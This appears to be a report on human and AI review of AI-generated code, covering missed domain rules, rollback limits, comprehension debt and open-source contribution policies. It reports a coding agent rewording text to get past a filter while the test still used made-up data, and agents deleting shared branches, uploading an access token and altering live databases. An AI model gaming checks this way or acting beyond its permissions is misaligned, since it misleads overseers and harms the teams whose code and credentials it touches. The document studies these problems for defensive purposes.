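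The test may overstate how well the reviewer catches errors. Zhou took 11 of the planted errors from objections the reviewer had raised in earlier work, so it had a good chance of recognising them. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of using another company's model from the benefit of having a review at all.

An agent can get past an automatic check by changing the wording without fixing what the check was meant to catch. In one case from ordinary use, the system, which rejects text containing words that often accompany invented results, stopped a test file because of the word "synthetic". The coding agent reworded the text and the AI reviewer approved the file. The test still used made-up measurements, although the lead agent had earlier told the coder that tests must never generate data. The made-up numbers were only there to test the tool, and the lead agent had itself asked for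 the test.

Zhou's reviewer keeps no memory from one submission to the next. Zhou cites research in which AI reviewers were more willing to approve insecure code when told somebody had already approved it. Human reviewers who see a colleague's approval may well react the same way.

### When the reviewer does not know the rule

A reviewer can read every line correctly and still approve a bug if not shown the rule that the code breaks. Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments, each with five short programs containing one planted bug. AI models reviewed every program five times.

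Claude found every textbook mistake, such as an error in calculating leap years, every time. The next bugs broke the rules of particular trades. At first, the comments in these programs stated the rules, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comment. Zietsman then replaced those comments with neutral descriptions. Claude still found three of the bugs in all five reviews and another in four. It never found the last, which was the use of the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In every review of that code, Claude raised a different concern and judged the code correct.

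The final experiment used four reviewing tools, two of them built on Anthropic's models:

| Rule the program broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When a "gas day" begins in the energy market | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
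| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Calculating an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel program used the jet reserve for piston aircraft and the piston reserve for jets. Claude stated in all five reviews that the swapped figures were the official ones. Gemini caught the mistake every time, so adding a different model would have helped with this error, though not with the medical rule, which all four models missed in every review.

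Small clues affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five reviews when an unused line of code hinted at it, but in only two after Zietsman removed that line. In an early run, Gemini opened the files containing the rules before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat its reviews without giving it access to them.

Executable scenarios, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can check, caught every bug in all three experiments. They had an unfair advantage, because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. Each experiment also used only five programs, too few to show how often AI reviewers miss such rules in ordinary work. The pattern is still plausible, and it probably matters most for rules that a company has never published, since no model can have learned them in training.

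This affects which changes can safely go unread. If the shop from the earlier example subtracts vouchers before deciding whether an order qualifies for free delivery, five AI reviewers may approve code that ignores vouchers because nobody told them the rule. An employee who has worked there for a month might spot the error at once. Writing the rule down where both the author and the reviewer can see it would take a minute or two and would help with every later change. People then spend their time working out which rules matter, which may be hard if experienced employees follow some rules they have never put into words.

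### What rollback cannot repair

Companies that merge unread code expect some faults to get through, so they try to find them early and undo them quickly. A staged release limits how many people a fault reaches at first. Suppose a product has a million users and the company gives a new version to 1% of them. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 would hit about ten people, instead of the 1,000 it would hit if everyone had the new version. If those ten complain or monitoring detects the failure, engineers can turn off the feature for everybody.

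Rarer faults can get through. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that nobody in the first group of 10,000 will run into it. The company can wait longer or enlarge the group before going further, but either slows the release.

Turning off a feature also doesn't reverse what it has already done. If a program sends one customer's records to another, the company can prevent a repeat but can't make the recipient forget them. If a change deletes part of a database, restoring the old code won't bring the data back, so the company needs a backup. If the program has charged people twice, somebody has to find and refund them.

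An agent can do this kind of damage before anyone reviews its code. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents did things users had not intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) in a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works like a password, to an internal computer cluster. Others attempted changes to a live database. Careful review or a quick revert of the finished pull request would not have prevented these actions. A company that exposes a token has to cancel it and check whether anyone used it. To prevent such cases, companies have to restrict what agents can reach or check their actions before they happen.

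Security holes often cause no symptoms. One of the bugs that paddo's second models found let a user read another user's files by disguising the slashes in a file's address. An ordinary user would never do this, so a staged release could reveal no problems while the hole remained. An attacker who found it might have weeks to copy files before anyone noticed, and the change would count as a success in the revert rate until then. Security checks therefore have to happen before the merge. Meta and Anthropic both have AI reviewers look for security problems at that point, but a hole that the reviewer misses may stay hidden much longer than a fault that crashes the program.

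A program's design can also get worse without any single change being at fault. Suppose agents write new code to calculate sales tax in 40 places because none of them found the existing code. Each version works and passes its tests. When the tax rules change, the team has to find and correct all 40, and customers will pay the wrong amount wherever it misses one. Reverting the latest change would remove only one of the copies. A risk score based on past incidents is unlikely to flag any of them, since none has caused an incident yet.

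Agents can help to clean up such code. Meta already uses runbooks to remove dead code and simplify overly complicated functions. Somebody still has to notice that the design is getting worse and decide what it should look like. A team that no longer reads every change could study a random sample. If one merged change in ten had a design problem, reading 30 a month would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one. At half an hour each, that would take 15 hours a month, however many changes the agents produced. A sample can show that a problem is common, but it leaves most instances unfixed and can easily miss a rare mistake that does a lot of harm.

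Adams and colleagues think Meta's developers have so far lost little of the knowledge they gain by reading each other's code, because the changes that RADAR handles without human review are unlike those people usually review. They expect the loss could grow as RADAR takes on more.

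## Is slower delegation a cost of the rule or its purpose?

Delegation is slower when people must understand AI-generated code before merging it than when they can merge it unread. Critics see that delay as waste, but defenders see some of it as the purpose of the rule. They argue that a team that understands its system can step in when an agent fails, that reviewers keep their skills, and that people who generate a lot of work have to spend some of their own time on it.

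The effect on those who generate the work is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a contributor spends five minutes prompting an agent, and a maintainer needs 40 minutes to find out that the change is useless. In one hour, the contributor can create 12 such changes, which take the maintainer eight hours to review. If the contributor must first spend half an hour understanding each change, the same 12 take them seven hours, and they would probably drop the weakest ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when a change arrives without reasons, evidence of testing or an owner.

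### Understanding put off until later

A team that merges code it doesn't understand adds to its comprehension debt. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build software engineering agents, most of whom also use agents to write their own code. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Agents also tended to add new logic on top of old functions and leave the old version in place, so a reader had to understand both.

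These developers knew they were putting off understanding the code. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one said, but added that they had no choice but to keep going. Lyu and colleagues therefore use "comprehension debt" more narrowly than usual, to mean understanding that a team knowingly defers while the code still works.

Putting off the work of understanding a change can be sensible. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by software practitioners. One practitioner describes a ten-minute fix turning into a four-hour investigation because nobody understood the system. Suppose those times were typical and studying a change took half an hour. A team that skipped the study would save 30 minutes now and lose 3 hours and 50 minutes if the change later failed. Leaving aside any other benefits of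 understanding the changes, studying every one would save time only if more than about 13% of them failed.

But people also need to understand code when they build on it, which happens far more often than an urgent failure, so the true threshold is probably lower. However, the benefit lasts only while someone who studied the change remembers it and still works there. An agent that could find the fault in 20 minutes would also remove most of the saving.

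Some of the developers interviewed already hand such repairs back to an agent and use automated tests to check the result. Others would keep the specification and tests and have an agent rebuild the code whenever it needs to change. Lyu and colleagues asked 80 practitioners to rate 12 practices for various problems. Of those who rated these two, 54% considered returning maintenance to AI effective and 67% considered rebuilding effective. These were two of the three lowest ratings. Returning maintenance to AI also leaves the team more dependent on the agent, with nobody ready to take over when it fails.

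### How shallow review could weaken reviewers

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, describe how the loss could feed on itself. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, had AI models label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the claims fitted together. The resulting theory includes this loop:

1. Agents produce more code than reviewers have time for, so reviewers look at each change less closely.
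2. Reviewers learn less from shallow reviews. They also spend less time writing code, which is where much of their skill comes from.
3. They form a poorer picture of their own codebase.
4. They are then less able to review the next change well, and the agents keep producing more.

If the theory is right, time spent on careful review partly serves to maintain the skill reviewers will need next year. But a rule could also weaken that skill if it keeps people reading agents' code all day, because they would get little practice writing their own, which the theory also links to weaker reviewing. Slower delegation would preserve skill only if it also limited the total amount people had to review.

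These three studies rest on what people say, so they are weak evidence of how common or serious the problem is. Fifteen of Lyu and colleagues' 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. Tavantzis and colleagues did not count how often each claim appeared, because bloggers are not a representative sample. Many of the 76 sources in their review also respond to a single February 2026 post by Margaret-Anne Storey, who co-wrote the review, so the sources are far from independent. Agarwal and colleagues say their proposed theory has not been validated, and warn that AI may have written some of the posts they used and that others promote products. The three studies do show that many developers share the same worries, and they suggest what to measure.

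Existing measurements are mixed. In public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the usual 14% for human-written ones by early 2026. Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Both could be true if more changes now get reviewed but each review is less thorough.

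Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones also depends on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who had examined the change. None of these figures measures skill. A company could measure it by testing the same reviewers on comparable sets of planted faults a year apart, in teams with and without the rule.

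### What has to wait, and who gets ahead

The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that human review of AI output can't work, and that we should "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." He expects overloaded reviewers to burn out, cut corners and eventually approve everything, so he concludes that AI should check AI. This is a strong objection to a rule that applies only to reviewers, but a rule that requires authors to understand and explain their work also limits output, provided they obey it.

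Delay can also be dangerous. An agent might find and repair a security hole in minutes, then wait two days for the only person who knows that part of the code. Risk tiering doesn't solve this, because a tiered policy tends to send security code to a person. A project could allow emergency merges but require someone to study the change within a week or revert it.

Useful security work may also be delayed when nothing slows AI-generated submissions. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of cURL, a widely used data-transfer program that offered payments for reports of security flaws. The share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, largely because of AI-generated reports, and the project ended the payments in January 2026. If each report took half an hour to check, the time needed to find one real flaw would have risen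 from about three hours to between 10 and 15 hours.

Competition is a harder problem because careless contributors can get more work merged. Suppose one contributor studies every change and submits 12 a day, while another studies none and submits 100. If the project merges 80% of the careful changes and 30% of the careless ones, the careless contributor gets 30 merged that day and the careful one about 10. That matters to people who want merged work on their CVs, which practitioners quoted by Afroz and colleagues believe is a common motive. Similarly, a company that doesn't take the time to understand its code can release features sooner and win customers before its comprehension debt causes trouble.

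This is a reason to apply the rule to everyone, not necessarily to drop it. Maintainers can apply it to everyone in their own project, but a company can't bind its rivals. The company may also be losing less by following the rule than it thinks. At one organisation in Lyu and colleagues' study, AI-generated code was on course to grow from about 4 million lines a year to 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase, and the organisation could not work out what the extra code was worth.

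A rule that people ignore may be worse than none if it makes reviewers less careful. Contributors can break a rule without knowing it exists. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four coding agents 106 real issues from 49 projects with such rules. When the file containing the rule did not load automatically, the agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs.

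Without prompting, no agent declined to contribute to a project that bans AI work. None left a step to a person where the rules required it, though each agent had only nine or ten valid runs of this kind. Telling an agent which rule it had broken worked well when the remedy was an extra step. After one such message, agents that had skipped required checks ran them at least 90% of the time, but no agent withdrew banned work in more than 23% of cases. The test did not include the newest models, which may behave better. Even so, a ticked box saying that a person has understood the change is poor evidence if neither the person nor the agent has read the rules.

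### Have the rules reduced poor submissions?

Nobody has shown that they have. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) surveyed 281 policies and listed many countermeasures against poor AI work, but left the question to future research.

The evidence about disclosure is slightly better. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compares 11 quantum computing projects with eight other scientific projects. All eight ask contributors to disclose AI use, and in the median project, 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included a disclosure. Only three of the quantum projects ask, and their median was 0.43%. Asking may raise disclosure about tenfold and still leave it rare, although the two groups probably differ in other ways. A few people can also distort such figures. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

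Afroz and colleagues measured the pressure on projects before most of the rules existed. They used data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 activity in 294 popular repositories, then compared the forecast with what happened. There were 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, or about 520 extra a week. Projects merged about 40% of pull requests from one-time contributors, compared with the roughly 50% the forecast implied. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that year. Maintainers may also have become stricter, so the lower merge rate doesn't prove that the submissions were worse.

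An organisation with many repositories could test whether a rule works by introducing it in a random half of them. It could then compare the two halves on reviewer hours per merged change and on how many good contributors leave. Counting rejected submissions would not be enough, because their number would also fall if the rule drove everyone away.

### Limits by number, reputation and time

A project can also slow AI-generated work without asking whether anyone understands it. Each kind of limit changes in a different way as AI improves:

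| What the limit depends on | Effect of better AI | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Tightens for honest people, who need longer to study harder changes; loosens for others, because AI gives better answers to reviewers | Anyone who can pass off an AI's answers as their own |
| Number of open submissions | Same number, but each can contain more or harder work | People with several accounts, or who combine many changes in one |
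| Reputation | Loosens, because a good record becomes easier to build | Patient attackers, and trusted people who stop checking |
| Waiting time | Same number of days, but each day's delay holds back more work | Anyone the rule doesn't cover |

Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once. A limit like this slows contributors down when reviewers fall behind. If each pull request stays open for two days, a contributor can get through at most three every two days. If the wait grows to six days, that falls to one every two days. Nobody has to judge whether the contributor is honest. But the limit delays good work as much as bad, and 100 contributors can still have 300 pull requests open, so it protects a popular project less than a small one. It also needs to be paired with a limit on size, or contributors will submit larger changes.

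Few projects have tried limiting the number of pull requests. Of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues counted, only three did this, while 91 involved closing poor pull requests with little or no review and 39 involved banning or blocking people.

Limits that apply only to newcomers could miss most of the growth. Afroz and colleagues estimated that there were about 520 extra pull requests a week, with about 497 from people who had contributed more than once to the same repository and only about 25 from one-time contributors. The repeat contributors include anyone who sent two bad pull requests and left, so not all of them were established members.

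Reputation systems limit who may submit, not how much. Ghostty requires newcomers to find a maintainer to vouch for them, and it keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI work, which other projects can use to block them too. This discourages careless work, but one unfair decision could get a person blocked from many projects. Vouching also doesn't limit how many agents a trusted contributor runs. Afroz and colleagues quote a practitioner who thinks some people are already building realistic GitHub profiles to attack software that others depend on.

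Vouching is also less popular than testing understanding. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures their projects were likely to adopt. 67% chose making contributors show that they understand their work, and 39% chose identity checks or endorsement by trusted members. If vouching kept out all casual contributors, a project would lose very little code, but it would also lose many of the people who might later have become maintainers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research from before coding agents in which casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2% of the commits.

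In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. He called this an experiment. The wait gives staff time to examine a model before using it to help build the next one.

A fixed wait takes up more of the time between models as progress speeds up. Fourteen days is about 8% of that time if a new model arrives every six months, and about 23% if one arrives every two months. The wait may also protect less, because a more capable model could take longer to assess and could do more once the wait ends. Waiting doesn't make anyone understand the work better either, since a pull request can sit untouched for two weeks. A comprehension gate at least requires someone to spend that time studying it.

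Anthropic also decides itself which models count as new and which work counts as capabilities research, and its competitors don't have to wait. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That would remove the disadvantage among companies the law covers, but developers in other countries wouldn't have to wait unless their governments adopted a similar rule.
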